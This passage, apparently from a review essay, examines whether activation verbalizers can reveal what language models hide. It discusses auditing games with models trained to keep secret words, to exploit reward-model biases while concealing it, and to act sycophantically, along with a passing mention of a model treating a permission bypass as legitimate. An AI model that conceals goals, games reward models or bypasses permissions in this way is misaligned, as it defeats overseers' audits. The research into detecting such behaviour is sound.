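without reading anything. Li and colleagues imitated this by asking a text-only Llama the same question 32 times with different random seeds and counting any success. On the shuffled set it got 0.19 for sports and 0.19 for board games, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Those two were the only attributes on which Patchscopes had significantly beaten the ordinary baseline.

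They also report that Patchscopes' average score on the original benchmark rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when they ran the evaluation jobs sequentially instead of in parallel. A difference of 0.1 between Patchscopes and another method may therefore be due only to how the jobs were run.

#### Were the facts there to read?

A verbalizer can't be blamed for missing information that the activations don't contain. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the fantasy facts by prompting it with the start of a sentence, such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". It completed 86% of the countries correctly and 50% of the board games. (By their own definition, then, these facts aren't strictly privileged, since prompting reveals them. What PersonaQA tests is whether a verbalizer can report something that the target knows and the input text doesn't contain.)

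A model can recall a fact when prompted without having it active at a particular moment. The activations came from the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which gives the model no obvious reason to retrieve a favourite drink. The probe's average of 0.25 suggests that layer 15 held some information, but not much. The probe could also have missed information, though, because 160 examples are very few for an input of 4,096 numbers. In this larger set, the target itself recalled only 20% of the countries, so the country scores are nearly worthless as a test of any method that reads the target.

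The zeros on the first fantasy set may also have occurred because a correct answer required the verbalizer to write "Veloria", a word it had never seen. It could fail at that even if it had detected that the person comes from some invented country. This limitation still matters in practice, since a verbalizer can only describe a model in terms available to the verbalizer itself.

So the shuffled and fantasy results, taken alone, overstate the case against verbalizers, because part of the failure may be due to activations that held little information. This objection applies less to the reverse test, which relies on answers that appeared when nothing in the target supported them.

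#### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues tested their more broadly trained oracles on PersonaQA. The original data was not public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people. They trained each oracle on the original model's activations, then applied it to a copy of the model that had learned the biographies.

On the three open models, accuracy was about 5% with no oracle training and about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but all the training mixtures scored within error of one another, so that result can't be attributed to the broader training.

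Giving the same answer for every person would usually score 3% to 5%, compared with the 14% observed, because a given answer often fitted only three to five of the 100 people. If each model faced 600 questions, one per person and attribute, 14% would be about 84 correct answers compared with 30 for the untrained model, a gap far too large to be sampling error. But an oracle could have learned to guess more shrewdly, for instance by favouring popular sports. Running the same oracle on the original model, which never saw the biographies, would measure how accurate such guessing is.

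Karvonen and colleagues point out that their targets' brittle knowledge may be another cause of the low scores. The targets correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. On the Llama and Qwen models, the oracle did better on the yes-or-no questions than the target it was reading. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracle may have had access to information that the target can't reliably use in a yes-or-no format.

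The secret-word test is stronger counterevidence than PersonaQA. Its prompt called for the word but contained no clue to it, so neither text inversion nor general knowledge can explain the oracle's successes. Activation oracles can therefore report some things that are only in the target, and the LatentQA decoder's failure on the shuffled set shouldn't be generalized to every verbalizer. But most of the oracle's answers about people were wrong, and nothing in an individual answer shows whether it came from the target.

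### The verbalizer's training

A verbalizer also has to learn what a description should look like. An NLA learns this in the imitation stage, when it learns to produce Claude's summaries. One experiment tested how much those summaries matter by changing the prompt Claude received for writing them and keeping the rest of the training the same. The Qwen 2.5 7B autoencoder with only 7.6% plausible claims was the control.

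In the most revealing version, Claude had to identify the important features of each passage and then write something related to them but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the imitation stage, this NLA's reconstructions explained only 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for the control. By the end of training the two had almost converged, at 0.68 and 0.70.

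The content of the explanations did not converge. A judge model split the explanations of 1,000 new passages into claims and counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage. The reward raised the share of plausible claims from 0.08% to 0.7% in the NLA with the false start and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in the control.

Training with this reward does remove some unhelpful text. In another version, every summary ended with Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within the first 100 rounds of training. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstruction. A false detail that changes with the passage can help the reconstruction, and the reward doesn't discourage details that do.

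The reconstruction behind the 99.3% probably didn't work from pure fiction, because Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, even when it was supposed to be making things up. That part of an explanation matters a lot for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the closing paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, still explained 0.67 of the variance. A few true fragments might account for most of the reconstruction, and false statements on roughly the right theme for some of the rest. The experiment also covered only one small and fairly old model, and used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, although it explained less of the variance (0.61).

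#### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true sentences

Anthropic counts an explanation of an activation as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that this tests whether the text contains enough information to identify the activation, which it can do even if it describes the activation wrongly.

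A thought experiment makes the objection precise. Take a finished NLA with describer D and rebuilder R, and let σ be a rule that swaps the words "cat" and "dog" wherever they occur. Replace the describer with one that outputs σ(D(h)), and the rebuilder with one that undoes the swap before it starts. The new pair produces

R(σ⁻¹(σ(D(h)))) = R(D(h))

which is the same reconstruction as before, and so it earns the same reward. Yet every explanation about a cat now mentions a dog. The describer and the rebuilder learn together, and all they need is to agree on a code. Only the imitation stage and the drift penalty hold that code to ordinary English, which is why false summaries at the start can do so much damage.

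Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, work out exactly what the reward measures. NLA training scales every activation h and every reconstruction u to length one, so the squared distance between them is 2 − 2h·u. Many different activations may receive the same explanation z. If μ(z) is their average, the expected error is 2 − 2μ(z)·u, and the rebuilder does best by pointing u in the direction of μ(z). The smallest possible error is then

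2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

This expression has no term for whether z is true. An explanation gets a high reward if the activations that share it point in similar directions, because their average then has a length close to one.

The formula also shows that an explanation can give true information without raising the reward. Lek and colleagues imagine four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. If the activation points right or left, the explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out the other two directions. But right and left average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no explanation.

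Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether real NLAs use this freedom to hide a code in their explanations. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information doesn't depend on exact wording or word order. This is good evidence against a hidden code, but it doesn't show that the explanations are true, because a false claim about a Korean chronicle would still be false in French.

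Deleting claims is a more relevant test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the passage worsened it more than removing an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy in individual transcripts to show which claims to believe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures the reconstruction's dependence on a single claim by reversing the claim and seeing how much the reconstruction worsens. In one case it reports, the reconstruction relied on the wording of a false claim.

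If true claims help more, longer training ought to make explanations more truthful. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, and it rose when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. They built an index by averaging the share of claims that the passage doesn't support and the number of writing defects per explanation. Over the course of training, the correlation between this index and the variance explained was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations deserve some caution because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction necessarily brings more confabulation.

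In their example of a failure, the passage says that the performer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave three different real names, all wrong. It correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names were made up.

In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations were not supported by the passage. Yet another model, given only the explanation, picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An explanation can evidently be very informative for choosing among options even when its individual claims are very unreliable.

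The first of those figures probably overstates how many claims about the target were false. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the passage neither stated nor implied it, so a correct report that the model suspected a trick could count as confabulation, even though researchers hope to find this kind of privileged information.

Lek and colleagues propose a partial remedy, Flow-NLA, in which the rebuilder receives a noisy version of the activation along with the explanation and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out "up" when the noisy activation lies between right and up. On the three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in unsupported claims. But the new reward still measures how well a text predicts an activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may continue to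 reward unsupported wording.

#### What oracles learn to report

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so training penalizes false answers. The choice of questions also shapes what the oracles report. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that LatentQA, part of the standard training mixture, asks for details of complicated prompts that are often hard to retrieve from the activations. An oracle can do well on such questions by recovering the prompt's text, but it still has to answer when it can't recover the text, so it may learn to guess.

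They built a replacement from the target model's own written reasoning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. It was told to make the question hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. They then trained the oracle on those activations and questions.

To measure the effect, they assembled AObench, a collection of tests that includes detecting sycophancy, predicting whether the model is about to backtrack, and finding secret words. A score of 0 is chance level. Replacing only LatentQA raised the average score over three training runs from 0.244 to 0.310. Three more changes raised it to 0.435: using activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, using text written by the target in the prediction task, and inserting the activations more strongly.

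The target model was the same throughout, so the 0.244 partly reflected a poorly trained oracle. This dependence on training is benign, because the new questions improved the oracle. But it makes a negative result from one oracle weak evidence about the model it reads. Bauer and colleagues add that the language models that judge open-ended answers are noisy and that several of their measures are sensitive to prompt wording, although the ranking of the recipes was stable across training runs.

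They also found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But its probability of "Yes" relative to "No" separated sycophantic from other cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. The oracle had picked up the information, but a bias from its training kept it out of the answer, so anyone who read only the answers would have concluded that there was nothing to find. Karvonen and colleagues also found that results depended on training details when they trained an oracle only on questions about instructions. It identified a user's gender in 91% of cases with the best learning rate, a setting for how quickly a model changes during training, but in only 65% with the second-best.

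Repeated sampling can filter out some bad answers. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time when it read one well-chosen token. When they took ten answers for each case and kept only the 19.4% of cases in which at least eight agreed, the oracle was right 94.3% of the time.

Agreement between samples is no protection if training has taught the oracle to leave something out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports such a case on Qwen3-8B. The paper fine-tuned target models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on those models' activations. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf".

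The effect was clearest on targets that gave hints about their word without naming it, and whose fine-tuning had consisted of nothing else:

| Oracle trained on the activations of | Exact word found | Word or close associate found |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The second row shows that training on any word-hiding model does some harm, but training on the same word does much more. On targets that had learned to refuse all requests for the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

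A linear probe could still detect the missing word inside the oracle that failed to report it. The word's rank among the oracle's candidate outputs fell behind mainly in the later layers, and undoing the fine-tuning in the middle-to-late layers partly restored the answers. It is less clear why the oracle learns to omit the word. One plausible reason is that the word left a trace in all the activations the oracle trained on but was never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to treat it as background.

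These were artificial secrets in a single 8-billion-parameter model, and nobody knows whether a naturally acquired goal would cause the same failure. But an auditor who suspects a model of hiding something might well train an oracle on that model, as was done here. The failing oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers, so asking ten times would not have exposed the problem. An oracle trained on a version of the model from before it acquired the secret would have been much more likely to find the word, provided that such a version exists and the auditor knows which one it is.

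## Do verbalizations reveal more than the transcript does?

An auditor can already read a model's prompts and replies, so a verbalizer is only worth using if it reveals something they don't. The best evidence that it can comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a model to hide something and measure how often an investigator finds it. Verbalizers have done much worse on behaviour that nobody planted, and in a test with more than a thousand labelled cases they added nothing measurable to the transcript.

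### Planted secrets

The secret-word test is one of three in which Karvonen and colleagues tried activation oracles on models trained to keep a secret. It covers 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word. In another test, the models were trained to answer as if the user were a man, or a woman, while denying that they knew the user's gender. In the third, Llama 3.3 70B was trained to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The researchers took activations from conversations in which the model did not reveal its secret and asked the oracle a single question. They wrote two versions of each question and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

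The oracles beat the best earlier interpretability method on all three tests. Their lead was large for the secret word but modest for the encoded instruction, at 59% against 52%. In a much simpler method that needs no activations, the investigator starts a user message with something like "The secret is" and lets the target model finish it. This prompting did better than the oracles on the encoded instruction, but the oracles did at least as well on the other two tests.

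In a fourth test, the oracle was used to identify what a model had been fine-tuned on. The six models tested had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same harmless prompt, and an auditing agent (a language model that carries out investigations) turned the oracle's answer into a hypothesis. The average score was 2 out of 5, the same as for a specialised method that needs tuning for each task and slightly higher than for prompting. A score of 2 means the agent named the field, such as risky finance. Higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model, and only one of the six models was misaligned outside its own field. The oracle therefore helped recover the topic of the training data, but the test provides little evidence about whether it can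 reveal hidden goals.

The NLA audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to testing for a hidden goal. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it would put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly score such recipes higher. To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

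Agents that could only talk to the target and run an NLA on it found this root cause. Earlier tools had not reliably made that possible without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found NLA explanations that attributed the chocolate to "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any version of the game. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, the NLA didn't help either, because a search for "reward model" turned up the fake study almost immediately.

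The source of the NLA's words in these wins is unclear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the target, so the NLA's weights already contained the fake study. The activation may have contained the idea of reward-model bias, or it may have contained only the chocolate recipe and triggered what the NLA had already learned about the study. Either is useful to an auditor, since both expose what the target learned. But only the first would show that the target was representing the bias as it wrote the recipe.

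The choice of layer mattered too. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never the reward model, so an auditor who picked that layer would probably have missed the root cause.

#### A fault that nobody planted

The same researchers used NLAs to investigate a real fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

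This is a useful discovery about a real model, but a reader without the NLA might also have made it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) checked this by describing the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asking for their five best hypotheses. Over ten attempts each, Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty translations first nine times and Opus 4.5 three times. For three other case studies from the NLA work, including the rabbit rhyme, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least eight times out of ten.

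The people who wrote these descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the descriptions more helpful than an investigator's first notes would be. An investigator with five hypotheses also still has to find out which is right. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues accept that NLAs can be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts. But they argue that a strong model can usually guess why a behaviour occurs, so the more valuable skill is telling the right guess from the wrong ones.

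### Activation oracles on safety tasks

In early 2026, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli et al.) tested the released oracles on tasks an auditor might care about, mostly using the written reasoning of Qwen3 32B, a model with no planted secret.

A judge model rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. A typical one, "The model is uncertain about its calculations", fits almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, when Qwen was working out how many ways plates could be arranged around a table, the oracle's answer mentioned the letters in the word BANANA. Bauer and colleagues report that their improved training reduces both problems only modestly.

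#### Sycophancy

The first task used about 200 moral dilemmas on which Qwen changed its answer when the user expressed a preference. Qwen then defended the new answer in its reasoning without mentioning the user. The oracle separated sycophantic replies from others with an AUC of 0.60 when given activations from the whole reply. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77.

Neither number is very reliable. The probe was scored on the examples it was trained on, so its score is probably too high. The post also describes a set of 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without it, but doesn't make clear how many cases were used to score the oracle. With 20 cases, the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.60 would run from about 0.35 to 0.85, so the oracle could be useless or quite good. With 200 cases, it would run from about 0.52 to 0.68. The oracle may also have picked up information that didn't show in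 its answers, as happened in the sycophancy test by Bauer and colleagues.

#### Missing information

The second task is better designed. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, one complete and the other missing a fact needed to solve it. They found bland phrases in Qwen's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and forced the same phrases into its reasoning on the incomplete versions. The oracle read activations from those phrases alone, so the words were identical in both conditions and only the context before them differed.

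| What the oracle read | Answers reporting missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete puzzle, Qwen's own words | 59% |
| Incomplete puzzle, Qwen's own words | 78% |
| Incomplete puzzle, words copied from the complete one | 57% |

The gap between 59% and 78%, which on its own would look like a modest success, disappears when the words are the same. The oracle's verdict then matched in 53 of 54 cases. The oracle never correctly named the missing fact. Its verdicts apparently depended on Qwen's wording, which anyone can read in the transcript.

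The experiment lacks a check that the information was in the activations. Activations from a phrase as bland as "No, because it's a" may contain little information about whether the puzzle can be solved, and a probe on the same activations would have helped to settle this.

In a third task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem just before Qwen gave it. It suggested 10 or 12 whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. Jakkli and colleagues note that the right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's possible outputs, but they didn't check.

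#### A reader with the same tokens

The oracle did better at explaining why Qwen was about to change course in its reasoning. In a multiple-choice test with four possible reasons, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text of the same tokens, such as ". Wait". But the test had only 15 questions, so the difference is 10 correct answers against 7. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.46, so the evidence for the oracle's advantage is clearly weak.

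The baseline is also too weak. An activation at "Wait" carries information about everything before it, while the word itself carries almost none. An oracle could therefore beat this baseline just by recovering some earlier text (text inversion), which an auditor would already have.

In a larger test, Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 points where Qwen changed course and asked the oracle open questions about the reason. About 230 answers were correct and specific. About 100 remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. These are the best candidates for answers that reveal something the transcript doesn't, but with 2,300 attempts some will be correct by chance, and the researchers didn't estimate how many.

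A follow-up on 15 cases is discouraging. The researchers edited the earlier reasoning to give Qwen a different reason to stop, but left the tokens that the oracle read unchanged. The oracle's answer changed to match the new reason in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it read.

#### Faint steering

In one experiment, the oracle clearly did reveal something that the text didn't. Jakkli and colleagues steered the model by adding a "pirate" vector to its activations. At low strength, the output looked almost the same as before, but the oracle detected a change that a language model reading the output did not.

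This shows that an oracle can detect a shift in the activations before it affects the text. But the test used only one concept, and it was unusually favourable because instructions to act like a pirate are a common example in the data used to train oracles to answer questions. A less familiar concept would be a harder test. The result may also explain the good scores in auditing games, since Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to have one quirk could work much like adding a vector for it.

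### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

An NLA would be especially valuable if it could show reasoning that never reaches the transcript. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026), oakhu and Ryan Greenblatt tested this. They gave three open models about 900 competition problems from American middle schools and Hungarian high schools and made them answer immediately, with no written working, so any reasoning had to happen inside the model. They then ran an NLA on the last activation before the answer, and five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 judged what each explanation revealed.

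Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B solved only 15% and 18% of the problems, respectively. A model may guess when a problem is far too hard, leaving no reasoning to find. The main results therefore come from the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of them. The table gives the share of explanations with each feature, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| What the explanation does | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
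|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% (71–94) | 47% (36–59) | 78% (63–89) | 38% (28–50) |
| Singles that answer out | 42% (28–58) | 0 of 78 | 44% (30–60) | 10% (5–19) |
| Hints at reasoning that might lead to it | 76% (61–87) | 14% (7–24) | 60% (44–74) | 21% (12–31) |
| Looks like a chain of reasoning | 16% (7–30) | 1 of 78 | 16% (7–30) | 0 of 78 |

The third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did much worse. Even for Gemma and Llama, only about one in six explanations before a right answer resembled a line of reasoning, and almost none did before a wrong answer. An auditor needs the opposite, because the errors are what need explaining. Only two explanations across Gemma's 763 wrong answers gave reasonable confidence that a particular mistake had produced the answer.

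The difference between right and wrong answers may arise because the NLA invents the working it describes. An NLA that can recover roughly what the problem was and what the model is about to answer can make up steps to connect them, and this is much easier when the answer is right. oakhu and Greenblatt could not rule this out. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake explanations from the problem statement alone, and the activation could be rebuilt from the best of ten fakes about as well as from the real explanation.

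An activation oracle for Qwen3 8B showed stronger signs of making up its output. Given activations from a problem's text, it produced fluent solutions that ended in the right answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen itself had got the problem badly wrong.

The NLAs were also too imprecise to convey much arithmetic. One problem was to work out how many cans of soup a dollar will buy. The researchers varied the price of a can and compared the NLA's reconstruction of each activation with the average activation over all the prices. For all three models, the average was closer to the true activation, so the NLA's errors were larger than the differences made by changing the price.

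#### A correction that almost any vector could make

In one case, the NLA's explanation seemed to reveal why Gemma gave an otherwise baffling answer. The problem asks for the smallest positive integer n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, because 65 and 63 are both composite, but Gemma answered 561. According to the NLA's explanation, the model was looking for the smallest pseudoprime, a composite number that passes a common test for primes. The explanation also mentioned the Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest.

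The researchers then edited the explanation to describe the actual problem and steered Gemma with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment. Gemma's answer changed to 6.

oakhu and Greenblatt repeated this causal check, which NLAs make possible, on 65 problems that seemed suitable. Steering with a problem's own vector corrected 11 of them, and steering with a vector from another problem corrected 10. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of very roughly −11 to +14. Steering in almost any direction sometimes moved Gemma off its wrong answer, so the original correction provides almost no evidence that the explanation was right. Claude Opus also easily guessed the confusion with Carmichael numbers from the problem and the wrong answer alone.

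These results are for small open models, and the tools may not be the only reason the verbalizations lacked reasoning. The NLAs read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the answer may not yet be determined. Linear probe results tentatively support this. The probes predicted the first digit or symbol of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1". Some of the missing reasoning may not have occurred by that layer, or may not have occurred at all.

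### Predicting what an edit would do

Mathematics is a narrow topic, and graders have to judge whether an explanation sounds like reasoning. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for a test that uses ordinary conversations and has measurable answers. Their test is based on counterfactual simulatability, the idea that a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do if the input were different.

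Their main example involves a code function, randomNum(max, min), that returns a random number. When asked to explain the code, Gemma 3 27B wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 replies. The parameter names may have misled it. If so, renaming them to "a" and "b" should remove the error, a prediction we can test without looking inside Gemma. After the renaming, only 1 of 30 replies made the error.

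Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), produces such cases automatically in four steps:

1. Run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly real conversations, and collect 30 replies to each.
2. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the replies and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent look for the cause by editing the prompt, collecting new replies, and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. It tries 5 to 15 edits.
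4. Have a judge model score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the answer key, rather than the explanations, which can be wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. True claims come from edits that changed it by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought each of those edits worth trying. The researchers filtered out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't replicate, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

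In the text-only baseline, a strong predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the whole transcript and one claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. They could not edit the prompt or steer Gemma, because that would amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

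#### No tool helped

The table gives each predictor's AUC.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

All nine scores with a tool are below the score without one. For Opus and GPT, the differences are tiny. For Gemini, the NLA and the sparse autoencoder lowered the score significantly.

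Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also varied how many calls Opus could make and how many tokens it could read at once. The results differed from the baseline by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. They don't report the intervals' endpoints, but a similar comparison in the paper, between a trained model and Opus on 1,497 claims, has an interval from −0.021 to +0.020. If the intervals for the tools are about as wide, the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a gain of around 0.01.

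This result is far better supported than most of those above. It held for a second target model, Qwen3 8B, and for the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims without the filters. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning, the transcript-only score rose to 0.87, which could have left the tools little room to improve on it. The researchers therefore looked separately at claims on which the transcript-only predictor had been unsure, and the tools didn't help there either. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

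#### The missing link

The predictors used the tools and sometimes benefited from them. In one case, Gemma misread a code snippet, and the predictor first assumed that the surrounding code had caused the error. But the NLA's explanations repeated the same wrong idea at every token and never mentioned the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor revised its prediction accordingly, and the new prediction was correct.

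In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site. The user hadn't named a channel, but Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations were about famous streamers. Because xqc is one, the explanations sounded plausible and led the predictor to the wrong answer, whereas the predictor with only the transcript had located the name in the default setting.

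Each claim in this test pairs a feature of the prompt with a behaviour. According to Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, the tools' outputs nearly always include both, but both are usually visible in the transcript. The outputs almost never include a statement that one causes the other. A judge model found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's output for only 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Checking every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

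Weaker clues were more common. A judge that didn't know which claims were true found some support for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The clues alone predicted the right answer with an AUC of 0.60. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved it by 0.001, so nearly everything they contained was in the transcript too.

The lack of causal statements may also explain how the tools misled the predictor. When the NLA changed the predictor's verdict, the new verdict was usually "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The predictor seems to have often treated a cause's absence from the NLA's output as evidence against that cause, which would only make sense if NLA outputs usually included causes.

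Denamganaï's hint experiment fits this pattern, since the explanations echoed a hint whether or not the hint had changed the answer. A small independent study by jaisood reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*.

#### Asking the target model

Self-report might do better, because the target model has access to all its activations, not just a few. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and a much larger Qwen model to judge the same kind of claim about their own behaviour. The training clearly worked. Before it, the small model always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't.

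On new claims, though, both models only matched Opus reading the transcript. To test whether they were using private knowledge, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, and Qwen on the data about Llama. Each model did as well on the other as the other did on itself. An earlier study with the same two models found that self-prediction had an advantage on planted hints, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues aren't sure why theirs did not. One possibility is that a model needs more training on such varied behaviour before any private knowledge shows.

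Free-form self-explanations were less useful. After training, they helped weak models predict the effect of edits but made strong models' predictions worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Why planted behaviour is easier to find

A planted secret tends to stand out. A model trained to hint at the word "moon" has something related to the moon in its activations even when the conversation is about something else. An investigator can list the concepts that a verbalizer reports at the start of the reply and pick out any that the prompt doesn't account for. The causes in CHIVE don't stand out this way, because words like "max" and "min" are already in the prompt. A tool that reports them only repeats what is visible in the transcript, while the investigator needs to know how the model used them.

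Narrow fine-tuning can exaggerate the contrast by leaving strong traces in activations, which is why 90% of the secret-word models' training data was ordinary conversations. Narrow training alone therefore does not explain the oracle's success on those models. But the details of training still matter a good deal, as the comparison of supervised fine-tuning with KTO showed, so a high score in one auditing game is a poor predictor of the score in another.

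The baseline also differs between the two kinds of test. In an auditing game, the transcript is uninformative by design, so any tool that recovers part of the secret looks good by comparison. In CHIVE, the answer key comes from edits to the prompt, so every true claim has a cause that a careful reader could in principle find there, and a tool can't earn credit for revealing something that was never in the prompt. The two kinds of test contradict each other less than they seem to. Verbalizers can sometimes detect what a model learned in training, but there is little sign that they can explain how it used the prompt.

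### How the test may understate the tools

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues give reasons for caution about their result. Most of the behaviours they studied are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would give a verbalizer more information to report. Investigators also tend to follow up on unusually specific or surprising outputs, and these may be more informative than the average output that CHIVE measures.

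Investigators often want to know what a model believed, and an edit to the prompt may not tell them. For example, Anthropic's safety reports on new models contain claims such as that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. A tool could be right about this without helping to predict the effect of an edit. But the researchers point out that the claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, which is also a prediction about cause and effect.

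CHIVE doesn't allow interventions, so it may miss another strength of verbalizations. Steering with edited NLA explanations was the most convincing part of the rabbit experiment, although the mathematics test shows that such evidence needs a comparison with unrelated vectors. The best achievable score on CHIVE is also unknown, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

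It is also unclear whether better tools could find the missing causal link. The link may be present in the activations, and verbalizers could then be trained to report it, perhaps on CHIVE's data. Or it may lie in the weights and the connections between layers, where a method that reads activations at a few points would miss it.

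## How much data does an interpretability finding need?

Many interpretability studies report a score with no confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) gives some idea of how common this is. It introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reviews interpretability research by reading the report, running the code and trying to reproduce the results.

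An evaluation of 30 research outputs found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them and at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results, in 80%. The most common consistency failure, also found in 80%, was missing information about statistical significance. To pass that check, a report had to give error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for its key results and explain what variability they captured.

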